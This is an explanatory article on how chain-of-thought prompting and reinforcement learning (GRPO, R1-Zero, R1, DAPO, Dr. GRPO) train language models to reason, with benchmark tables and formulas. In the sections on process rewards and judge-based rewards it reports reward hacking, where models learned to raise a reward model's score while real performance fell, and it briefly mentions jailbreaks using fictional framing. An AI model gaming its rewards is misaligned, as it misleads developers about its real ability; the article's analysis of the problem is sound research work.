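# Training language models to reason with reinforcement learning: OpenAI's o1 and its successors

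## What is a chain of thought, and what does prompting for one achieve?

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a large language model, which is a program trained to continue text. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, to train o1 to write out a long stretch of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced the model, made two claims for this training that later evidence can test. The first is that o1 learned "to try a different approach when the current one isn't working". The second is that a model which reasons about its safety rules is harder to jailbreak, or trick into breaking those rules with a prompt that, for instance, presents a dangerous request as a scene in a novel. OpenAI has since deprecated o1, but the leading models that followed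 also learn to reason through reinforcement learning.

Chains of thought are older than o1. *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024), published on the day of the release, describes the new models as a "specialized extension" of a prompting trick that users had played with for a couple of years. To understand what the training added, we need to know what the trick could already do and why writing out steps should help a language model.

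### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary to come next. The software running the model picks one of them, either the most probable (greedy decoding) or a random draw weighted by the probabilities (sampling), adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, write the greedy case as

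$$x_{n+i+1} = \mathrm{TF}(x_1, \ldots, x_n, x_{n+1}, \ldots, x_{n+i})$$

TF is the model, a transformer, which is the network design behind almost all large language models. The first *n* tokens are the question, and the model wrote the other *i*. The next token depends only on the text so far.

The probabilities come from the model's weights, the many numbers inside it that training adjusts. Developers first run the model over an enormous body of text and change the weights so as to reduce

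$$-\sum_t \log p(y_{t+1} \mid y_1, \ldots, y_t)$$

which is a penalty for giving a low probability to the token that really did come next. A model with this training and no other is a base model. Supervised fine-tuning continues in the same way on a much smaller set of example responses, so that the model learns to reproduce responses like them. Reinforcement learning works without example responses. The model writes its own, each one receives a number called a reward, and the weights shift to make high-reward responses more likely. Prompting leaves the weights alone and changes only the text that the model starts from.

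Extra text can help because it lets the model do more steps in sequence. A transformer passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all the positions in the text in parallel, so a result can build on an earlier one only from one layer to the next. The depth of the stack therefore limits how many sequential steps the model can do before it produces a token, however hard the question is. Each new token goes back in at the bottom of the stack, so a chain of *T* tokens allows on the order of *T* more sequential steps.

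Li and colleagues proved a version of this. Without a chain, a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in AC⁰, a class that shallow circuits can solve in parallel. With *T* intermediate tokens, and internal vectors that grow slowly with the length of the input, it can compute anything that a logic circuit of *T* gates can. In their experiments, small transformers trained to answer inherently serial tasks directly needed many layers or failed, while those trained to write the steps succeeded once they had more than a few layers. One such task was to compose a long series of permutations, which is like following cups on a table through many swaps. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain that grows with the logarithm of the input length adds little power, but one that grows in proportion to the input length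 adds real power on sequential problems.

These theorems concern what some setting of the weights could compute. They do not promise that training on ordinary text will find that setting.

The other benefit is memory, because the model can read back the intermediate results it has written. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch, and buys 6 more. Asked how many apples the cafeteria has, a model that answered at once wrote 27. When the prompt led it to write the steps first, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3, then that 3 + 6 = 9, and gave the correct answer of 9. To answer at once, the model had to do both operations before writing anything. When it writes out the steps, the 3 is already in the text by the time it starts the addition, and it can read the 3 just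 as it reads the question.

Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, give a case that caught out much stronger models. They asked for the value of

$$\frac{(x^2-1)(x+1)}{x^3-x} - \frac{1}{x}$$

at x = π. The expression simplifies to 1 for any x where it makes sense, so π is a distraction. GPT-4o and Claude, two of the leading models of the time, never got it right when they answered directly. An instruction to work step by step produced the factoring and cancelling that makes the problem easy.

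### Three ways to prompt for steps

Wei and colleagues made the method famous in January 2022. At the time, people usually prompted a model by showing it a few questions with answers, then asking a new one. Wei and colleagues added handwritten reasoning before the answer in each of eight examples and changed nothing else. Their main test was GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems. The change raised the score of PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, from 17.9% to 56.9%. This was slightly above the previous best of 55%, achieved by a GPT-3 model fine-tuned for the task and a second model trained to check its answers.

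The gain depended on the model's size and on whether the problem needed several steps. Chains of thought hurt most models under 10 billion weights, which wrote fluent steps that did not follow from each other. PaLM's 8-billion-weight version, for example, scored 4.9% without a chain of thought and 4.1% with one. On questions that needed only one operation, the gain was tiny or negative.

Two control experiments in the same paper help to explain what the chain does. In one, the prompt led the model to write a row of dots before answering, about as many as there were characters in the equation it needed. In the other, the reasoning came after the answer. On LaMDA, another Google model, direct answering scored 6.5% on GSM8K and a normal chain of thought scored 14.3%. The dots scored 6.4%, and reasoning after the answer scored 6.1%. So extra tokens alone are not enough, at least in such small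 numbers. This still fits the serial account, because a dot is the same whatever the model has computed so far and can't carry an intermediate result to the next step. The second control shows that the reasoning has to come before the answer to improve it. It also rules out the idea that the examples merely prime the model for mathematics, because they were all still in the prompt.

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model could reason without the eight examples. The researchers put "Let's think step by step" after the question, then followed the model's response with a second phrase, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", to get a final number. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, the score rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Since "Let's think step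 by step" contains no arithmetic, whatever the model needed to do the sums was already in its weights, and the prompt only made it more likely to write the kind of text in which people work things out.

One of the gains in that paper depended on the phrase used to extract the answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take a few facts to answer, prompting for steps appeared to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. But with a different extraction phrase, direct answering scored 54.3%, and the gain disappeared. On CommonsenseQA, the steps lowered the score. The arithmetic results barely changed with the new phrase, and the evidence for prompting for steps is strongest in arithmetic.

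Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, kept the worked examples and changed how the answer gets chosen. Rather than take one greedy response, they sampled 40 responses to the same question, ignored the reasoning in each, and returned the most common final answer. In symbols, with final answers *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, the method returns

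$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

This is a majority vote, although the winning answer needs only more votes than any other. It raised PaLM 540B's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The researchers attribute the gain to correct solutions reaching the same number even by different routes, while mistakes lead to many different answers. If only 14 of 40 samples are correct, the correct answer still wins as long as no single wrong answer appears more than 13 times. But if a model makes the same mistake in most samples, the vote will select that wrong answer.

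Voting multiplies the test-time compute, the computation used for answering rather than for training, by the number of samples. It also needs answers that can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it doesn't work for essays or proofs. The 40 attempts are also independent, so a later one can repeat an earlier one's mistake. Because votes and single answers give such different scores, researchers now label which one they are reporting. The label pass@1 means the chance that one sampled answer is right.

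Kojima and colleagues set results for all three methods side by side for the same model on the same benchmark:

| PaLM 540B on GSM8K (% correct) | Direct answer | Steps | Steps with majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples in the prompt | 12.5 | 43.0 | 70.1 |
| Examples in the prompt | 17.9 | 56.9 | 74.4 |

Accuracy rises far more from left to right across the table than from top to bottom. When the answer is chosen by a vote over several chains, the hand-written examples add about four points. These scores are now out of date, and by the time of o1's release OpenAI considered GSM8K too easy to tell the best models apart.

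### What prompting cannot supply

A prompt can only elicit behavior the model has already learned, and a base model learned from text that people chose to publish, which mostly contains solutions rather than the work of finding them. Xiang and colleagues illustrate this with the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, about a line that pivots from point to point through a finite set. The published solution takes a few sentences and needs no advanced knowledge, yet only a handful of more than 600 contestants found it. Most tried standard tools, such as drawing the outer boundary of the set, and got nowhere. Those who succeeded experimented with the geometry first. The written proof starts by choosing a line that splits the points about evenly, a step that looks pointless until one knows how the proof ends, so whoever writes it down has already solved the problem.

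In their notation the question *q* leads to a series of unrecorded thoughts *z*, and only then to the written steps *s* and the answer *a*:

$$q \to z_1 \to \ldots \to z_K \to (s_1, \ldots, s_n, a)$$

Solutions to the windmill problem are easy to find online, but few texts discuss why the obvious approaches fail. A model trained on such text learns to produce the solution *s* directly after the question *q*. This works for school algebra, where the textbook steps are the ones a person would take to find the answer. When a problem requires exploration, the model has to start writing up a solution before it has found one.

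In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search 200,000 documents from two mathematical training collections for passages where the writer checks a result or backtracks, meaning drops one approach and resumes from an earlier point. Both were infrequent, even in this mathematical text. The researchers also found that Qwen-2.5-3B, a small base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, already checks and backtracks at a noticeable rate, while Meta's similar-sized Llama-3.2-3B hardly does, so how much of this behavior a prompt can draw out varies with the base model.

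Experiments on small models suggest that the omission hurts performance. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, trained two identical models from scratch on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. One model saw 500,000 clean solutions. The other saw records of search programs' attempts at the same puzzles, including dead ends, and only about 57% of those records reached the target. The model trained on search records solved 51% of new puzzles, compared with 26% for the model trained on clean solutions. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports a similar result on synthetic maths problems, where training on text that contained mistakes followed by corrections raised accuracy from 78% to 95%. A model trained on error-free text gained only two points when it could redo a step after a detected error. These are toy settings with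 artificial text, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a model trained on the whole web, but they make it hard to argue that a model will learn to recover from mistakes by training only on error-free text.

A second gap, which better text alone would not close, is that neither a prompt nor a base model's training favours reasoning that reaches a right answer. Training penalises the model for predicting the next token poorly, and a fluent derivation with a sign error can be as predictable as a correct one. The problem showed up when Wang and colleagues weighted each response's vote by the probability the model gave that response, adjusted for length. Accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1%, against 74.4% when every vote counted equally. The model gave its good and bad solutions about the same probability, so these probabilities were nearly useless for telling them apart.

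Fine-tuning on human-written reasoning helps, but it has limits. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI's report on a Chinese reasoning model whose training method is public, argues that such examples are hard to produce in bulk and that a model trained to imitate them cannot far surpass the people who wrote them. DeepSeek instead let the model generate its own reasoning without restrictions and rewarded it when the final answer was correct.

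## How does reinforcement learning train a model to reason?

DeepSeek trained its reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper on a smaller maths model, introduced the algorithm. R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. R1, the version meant for general use, went through alternating rounds of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

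### One training step

A training step starts with a question whose answer the developers already have, such as a competition problem with a numerical solution. The model writes a group of complete responses, called rollouts, each with its own chain of thought and final answer. The rollouts differ because the software draws tokens at random, so some may reach the right answer while others fail. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, ignoring the reasoning, and assigns a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This is called a verifiable reward because a fixed check computes it.

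GRPO then turns the rewards into advantages. The advantage of a rollout is how much better it scored than the others for the same question. For *G* rollouts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, it is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The training software then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the four correct rollouts more likely and those of the twelve wrong ones less likely.

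Rare results change the model more. If only one rollout in 16 is correct, its advantage is +3.87 and the others get −0.26 each. On an easy question where 15 of the 16 are correct, each correct rollout gets only +0.26, so it barely changes the model.

If all 16 rollouts are wrong, or all 16 are right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. The model can therefore learn only from questions it already solves some of the time. A model with a 1% chance of solving a question has about a 15% chance of producing at least one success in a group of 16. With a 0.1% chance per attempt, that falls to 1.6%. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested six base models by sampling eight responses to each of 500 maths questions, and all six produced enough correct answers for reinforcement learning to begin.

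Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so when a model makes a mistake, corrects it and gets the right answer, training reinforces the mistake as strongly as the correction. When a single error leads to a wrong answer, the correct steps in that rollout also become less likely. A single rollout is therefore poor evidence about any one step, and the method relies on averaging over many. In the example above, the four positive advantages add up to 6.9 and the twelve negative ones to −6.9, so the increases and decreases roughly cancel for a phrase that occurs in all 16 rollouts. A step becomes more likely overall only if it occurs at a higher rate in successful rollouts than in failed ones.

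### The GRPO objective

*DeepSeekMath* writes the quantity that training tries to increase as

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\big(S_{i,t} - \beta D_{i,t}\big)\Big]$$

$$S_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}$$

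The sums run over the rollouts in a group and the tokens in each rollout. *S* carries the learning signal from the rewards, and *D* is a penalty explained below. θ is the model's weights, *q* is the question, *o*ᵢ is rollout *i*, and |*o*ᵢ| is its length in tokens. 𝔼 is an average over questions and the rollouts sampled for them. The ratio ρ is the probability that the current model gives a token, divided by the probability that the model gave it when it wrote the rollout. It starts at 1. To increase 𝒥, the software must raise ρ where the advantage is positive and lower it where the advantage is negative.

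On the first update, when every ratio is still 1, this is very close to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own rollouts, except that each rollout is weighted by its advantage. If the advantage is negative, training makes that rollout less likely. *DeepSeekMath* describes several training methods in this way, with supervised fine-tuning as the case in which every example has a weight of 1.

Clipping limits how far one batch of rollouts can change the model. Long rollouts take time to generate, so developers use each batch for several updates. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 smaller batches, with one update for each. By the last update, the model has changed 15 times since it generated the rollouts. When a token has a positive advantage and its ratio passes 1 + ε, the clipped term stops growing, so raising the token's probability further brings no gain.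 When the advantage is negative and the ratio falls below 1 − ε, lowering the probability further brings no gain either. Taking the minimum of the two terms means that the unclipped term still applies if earlier updates moved a token's probability in the wrong direction, so later updates can correct it.

Most implementations set ε to 0.2, which lets a token's probability rise from 0.50 to 0.60 before the limit applies. DeepSeek set it to 10 for R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, so a token could become eleven times as likely before clipping began. The lower limit of −9 had no effect, since a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a low value cut off the learning signal for many tokens and hurt performance, while a very high one could make training unstable.

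The last term is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from earlier in training. For each token it is

$$D = x - \log x - 1, \qquad x = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}$$

which is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. It estimates a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. DeepSeek gave the penalty a small weight, β = 0.001, and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so it slowed the drift without fixing how far the model could go in the end. The penalty is a legacy of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model, trained on people's preferences, predicts how much people would like a response. Those predictions are reliable only for text similar to what the second model saw in training, which is a reason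 to keep the first model near its starting point. As Liu and colleagues point out, a fixed check of the answer doesn't become less accurate when the model's writing changes, and they drop the penalty altogether.

GRPO is a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for training language models on human feedback. PPO estimates advantages with a value model, a second network about as large as the model being trained, which predicts the final reward from a partial response. DeepSeek argues in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the journal version of its report, that long chains of thought make this prediction especially hard because the model may later revise what it has written. In a comparison on competition maths, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when PPO used its common default setting, but it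 came close after tuning. GRPO's advantage is therefore mainly that it needs less memory, computation and tuning.

### R1-Zero

DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion weights, and applied reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first. In a short prompt, DeepSeek instructed the model to reason first and then answer, with markers around each part. The reward had two equally weighted components. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer matched the reference for maths or passed test cases for code. The format reward depended on whether the reasoning was between the right markers. Once every rollout in a group follows the format, they all receive the same format reward, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward.

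The supplement describes the reasoning questions: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 programming competition problems, 8,000 bugs from real software projects, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. The multiple-choice questions show a weakness of rewarding only the answer. A random guess among four options earns the full reward a quarter of the time, and training then strengthens whatever reasoning came before the guess.

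Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 rollouts per question. Training lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts. DeepSeek limited each rollout to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, then doubled the limit to 65,536.

The main measure of progress was AIME 2024, a US mathematics contest for strong high-school students. R1-Zero's pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and majority voting raised the final model's score to 86.7%. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, accuracy on the three easier levels soon reached 90–95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%. Responses also grew longer throughout, although the training did not reward length, and self-correcting phrases became more common. Accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, which DeepSeek attributes to the higher limit on response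 length.

R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, could have seen the AIME 2024 questions, because its training text was collected up to July 2024, months after the exam. DeepSeek removed passages that shared ten-word sequences with test questions and took its maths training questions from competitions before 2023, but it acknowledges that such a filter misses paraphrases. CNMO 2024, a Chinese olympiad contest, is a better test because it was held after the text was collected. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, so leaked answers can't account for most of the model's ability.

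The run took 198 hours on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that is about $202,000, on top of the far larger cost of making the base model. The base model seems to matter a great deal. DeepSeek's earlier attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion weights brought no meaningful gain on AIME, and the models' longer responses became repetitive. Yet Liu and colleagues reached 43.3% on AIME 2024 after a 27-hour run on eight chips, using a 7-billion-weight model from Alibaba that had already been trained extensively on mathematics.

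### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was awkward to use because its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and because its reinforcement learning had covered only problems with checkable answers. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it in four stages.

The first stage, which DeepSeek calls the cold start, was supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand long chains of thought. R1-Zero generated responses, and DeepSeek kept only the readable ones with correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek chose this style largely for commercial reasons, since users found first-person reasoning more engaging. It warns that the style might lead people to trust the model too much, and that it reflects the company's design choices and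 isn't evidence of human-like intelligence.

Next came reinforcement learning much as for R1-Zero, with an added reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language.

For the third stage, DeepSeek used the model from the second to produce new training examples. It sampled several responses to each question and kept the correct ones, a procedure known as rejection sampling. Simple rules could not check the answers to some questions, so DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model, compared those responses with a reference answer. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added 200,000 on writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks. It then fine-tuned the base model afresh on the whole set, so the new model benefited from the second stage's training only through these examples.

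The final stage was another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. DeepSeek still used rule-based rewards for reasoning questions. For general requests, it used two reward models, networks trained to predict how good a response is, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses that DeepSeek-V3 had compared. To keep the model from favouring long responses, DeepSeek matched the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses across the dataset.

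*DeepSeek-R1* reports scores after each stage:

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces rating (programming) | IF-Eval (following instructions, %) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred responses, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 1444 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 after cold start | 59.0 | 1534 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 after first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 1687 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 after second fine-tuning | 78.1 | 1746 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
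| R1, final | 79.8 | 2029 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

After the cold start, the model scored 19 points lower on AIME than R1-Zero, and the first round of reinforcement learning recovered most of that loss. The finished R1 is hardly better than R1-Zero at contest mathematics. It scores lower on CNMO 2024 (78.8% against 88.1%) and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). Its large improvements are in programming, following instructions and writing responses that a judge model prefers.

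### Why DeepSeek rewarded answers and not steps

Training a model on its own successful reasoning predates these models. STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, has a model write chains of thought, fine-tunes it on those that lead to correct answers, and repeats the process. R1's third stage does much the same. In terms of the objective above, correct chains have a weight of 1 and wrong chains a weight of 0, so the model learns nothing from the wrong ones. GRPO also uses wrong chains, by making them less likely, and gives more weight to a correct chain when correct chains are rare.

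Both methods use an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. The alternative, which Lightman and colleagues studied in 2023, is a process reward, which scores each step of the reasoning. Process rewards could solve the problem of every token getting the same credit. *DeepSeekMath* describes a form of GRPO in which a trained model scores each step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps. A mistake would then lower the advantage of tokens in that step and the steps before it, but not in the steps after it.

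DeepSeek tried process rewards while developing R1 but gave them up. In the supplement, DeepSeek explains that the steps in general reasoning are hard to separate, and that judging whether an intermediate step is right is even harder. Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labels are too slow to produce in bulk. DeepSeek also expected reward hacking, in which a model finds responses that score well without being good. A scoring network makes errors, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce any text that exploits them. Developers can retrain the network as they find errors, but that takes more computation and complicates the training.

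The concern about hacking applies to every kind of learned reward model, and DeepSeek found evidence of it with its own helpfulness model. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising over several hundred steps while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, and never for reasoning questions.

DeepSeek also abandoned the kind of tree search that worked for the Go program AlphaGo. A text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves, and the search depends on a value model that proved hard to train.

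Rule-based checks can also reward wrong answers, because a program can pass a weak set of tests without solving the problem. Programming contests often keep their official tests private, so DeepSeek had a language model write candidate tests for its problems. DeepSeek then threw out tests that known correct programs failed and kept those that exposed known faulty programs.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about o1

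It is not known how much of this applies to o1. OpenAI said that it used a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" on the chain of thought and that the process was "highly data-efficient". It published two plots of accuracy on AIME, one against training compute and the other against test-time compute. Accuracy rose smoothly in both, but the horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each gain of the same size takes several times as much compute as the last.

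In the announcement, OpenAI does not name the algorithm, reward, training data or base model, or state whether supervised fine-tuning came first. OpenAI did use a "learned scoring function" to pick the best of 1,000 finished responses to a question. It therefore had a model for judging solutions, but it may or may not have used one as a reward in training.

The R1 report is much more open, but outside researchers still could not reproduce the results from it alone. In *DAPO* (2025), a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied plain GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba base model. The trained model scored 30% on AIME 2024, compared with the 47% DeepSeek had reached from the same base model. The team concluded that the R1 report might have omitted important details.

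### Corrections to GRPO

One problem comes from dividing by |*o*ᵢ|, the length of the rollout. Suppose two wrong rollouts each have an advantage of −0.58, but one has 500 tokens and the other has 5,000. Each token in the long rollout is penalised a tenth as much as each token in the short one, so the model drifts towards long wrong answers. Among correct rollouts, the division favours short ones. Liu and colleagues identified this bias in GRPO and found the same division in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's original formula does not contain it.

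Some of the growth in response length during training goes with real improvement and some is a side effect of the GRPO formula, although people often take longer responses as a sign that a model is learning to reason. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH questions with and without the correction. Responses grew in both runs while the reward was rising. After the reward levelled off, they kept growing with ordinary GRPO but not with the correction, which also made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy.

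It is unclear how much of R1-Zero's growth comes from the second cause. Unlike the objective in *DeepSeekMath*, the one printed in *DeepSeek-R1* uses a single ratio for the whole response and doesn't divide by length, but the training code may have differed from what was printed.

Researchers also disagree about how strong the bias is. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) accepts the mechanism but argues that the effects of correct and wrong responses largely balance in GRPO, so the bias becomes serious only in GSPO, a later variant that clips whole responses at a time. By contrast, *RL in Name Only* (2025) found that models trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer responses than models trained only on correct ones, which fits the claim that failures drive the growth.

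Liu and colleagues call their corrected version Dr. GRPO. It replaces the division by length with a constant and drops the division by the standard deviation, which changes how much each question counts. A question with one success in 16 attempts has about half the total weight of an evenly split one in ordinary GRPO, but less than a quarter in Dr. GRPO. Liu and colleagues regard the extra weight GRPO gives to very hard and very easy questions as a bias, but it isn't obviously harmful, since a model has the most to learn from hard questions. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reports a simulation in which GRPO put 17.0% of its learning signal into questions with success rates below 10% or above 90%, compared with 14.3% for Dr. GRPO. The simulation treats every question as separate, so it can't show whether progress on one helps with another.

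The *DAPO* team made several changes to its 30% baseline, adding them one after another:

| Change | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore rollouts cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Penalise length gradually near the limit | 41 |
| Give every token in a group equal weight | 42 |
| Replace groups that are all right or all wrong | 50 |

The first and last changes account for 14 of the 20 points, though each gain depends on the order in which the team added the changes. A rollout that hits the length limit has no final answer and counts as wrong, even if its reasoning was sound, so the penalty is partly noise. Groups without a mix of right and wrong answers give no signal, and they become more common as the model improves. DAPO keeps drawing questions until it has a full batch of mixed groups. This takes more sampling per step, but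 the model reached the same accuracy sooner.

DAPO's change to clipping helps keep the rollouts varied. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. Ordinary clipping therefore restricts unusual continuations more than those the model already prefers. In the team's early runs, responses to some questions became nearly identical, which left GRPO little to compare. DAPO raises ε to 0.28 for increases in probability and keeps it at 0.2 for decreases. DeepSeek's setting of 10 loosens the limit on increases much further.

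DAPO also drops the penalty for drifting from a reference model, and it simplifies the answer check by rewriting questions so that every answer is a whole number. If the original answer has the form (*a* + √*b*)/*c*, the new question asks for *a* + *b* + *c*. The finished system beat DeepSeek's 47% in half as many training steps.

### Recipes in 2026

Published research in 2026 still builds on GRPO with these repairs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, presents Dr. GRPO and DAPO as standard tools, along with RLOO, an older related method. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses DAPO's dataset, clipping limits and groups of 16 but changes how the model samples. In one rollout per group, an earlier model already trained with reinforcement learning replaces tokens where its predictions differ strongly from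 the current model's. This is meant to reduce the time spent searching for successes from scratch. *Frontier Learning* (2026) uses groups of eight and no drift penalty, except in long runs, where it adds a tiny penalty and the higher clipping limit. The format reward has also become optional. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits it on the grounds that it can hinder exploration. All of these are academic experiments on models of at most about 8 billion weights, and they don't show what the leading companies do.

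A larger change is the spread of reinforcement learning to tasks without a checkable answer, such as writing and advice. The usual approach keeps GRPO but replaces the fixed check with a language model as judge. In *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026), a 14-billion-weight judge compares each rollout with a reference answer and scores it from 1 to 10. In another version, the judge turns the reference into a rubric, a list of what a good response should contain, and then scores rollouts against it. *MatrixReward* (2026) describes methods that rely less on exact scores. One keeps only the order of the rollouts in a group, and another pairs them off in knockout tournaments.

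A rubric can give partial credit, so two rollouts are less likely to tie than under a pass-or-fail check, and fewer groups end up with no signal. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tests this by comparing a graded reward with a binary one, but the comparison is uneven. The researchers replaced groups without a signal in the graded runs and left them in the binary run to show how often learning stalls there. A binary reward with DAPO's resampling would be a stronger baseline.

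When judges or rubrics supply the reward, a model can learn to score higher while giving worse answers, the same problem that led DeepSeek to avoid learned rewards. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on training with rubrics, addresses this with a different kind of rubric and subtracts up to half a point from responses that run too long. DeepSeek considered the problem unsolved for tasks such as writing, and for those it relied on human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

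Some methods do without both judge and reference answer. One rewards a rollout for agreeing with the majority of its group, which works only where answers can match. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, reward the shape of the reasoning instead. Their software splits a chain of thought into steps, groups similar steps together, and draws a network with a link wherever the reasoning moves from one group to another. The reward is

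$$\tfrac{1}{2}C + \frac{1}{1+L}$$

where *C* measures how densely neighbouring groups link to each other and *L* is the average number of links between two groups. Nothing in it depends on whether the answer is right. Even so, it raised the average score of Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, from 64.5% to 72.2% on four maths benchmarks. GRPO with correct answers reached 71.7%, and rewarding agreement with the majority reached 71.1%. Qwen3-4B could already reason at length before this training, so the result does not mean that a base model could learn to reason without answer checks. It does suggest that for a model at this stage, much of the gain comes from something other than being told which answers are right.

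## What does the training add that prompting does not?

The first evidence came from OpenAI's comparison of o1 with GPT-4o, a chat model without this training. On the 2024 AIME, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, or 1.8 out of 15, and o1 solved 74%, or 11.1 out of 15. An appendix to the same post gives GPT-4o a slightly lower score and adds o1-preview, the early version that OpenAI released on the day of the announcement:

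| Benchmark | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one answer (%) | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 (%) | 13.4 | 56.7 | 83.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, one answer (%) | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1258 | 1673 |
| MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (%) | 88.0 | 92.3 | 90.8 |

On Codeforces, GPT-4o rated higher than 11% of human competitors and o1 higher than 89%. On GPQA Diamond, the gain varied by subject. From GPT-4o to o1, scores rose from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics and from 40.2% to 64.7% in chemistry, but only from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology.

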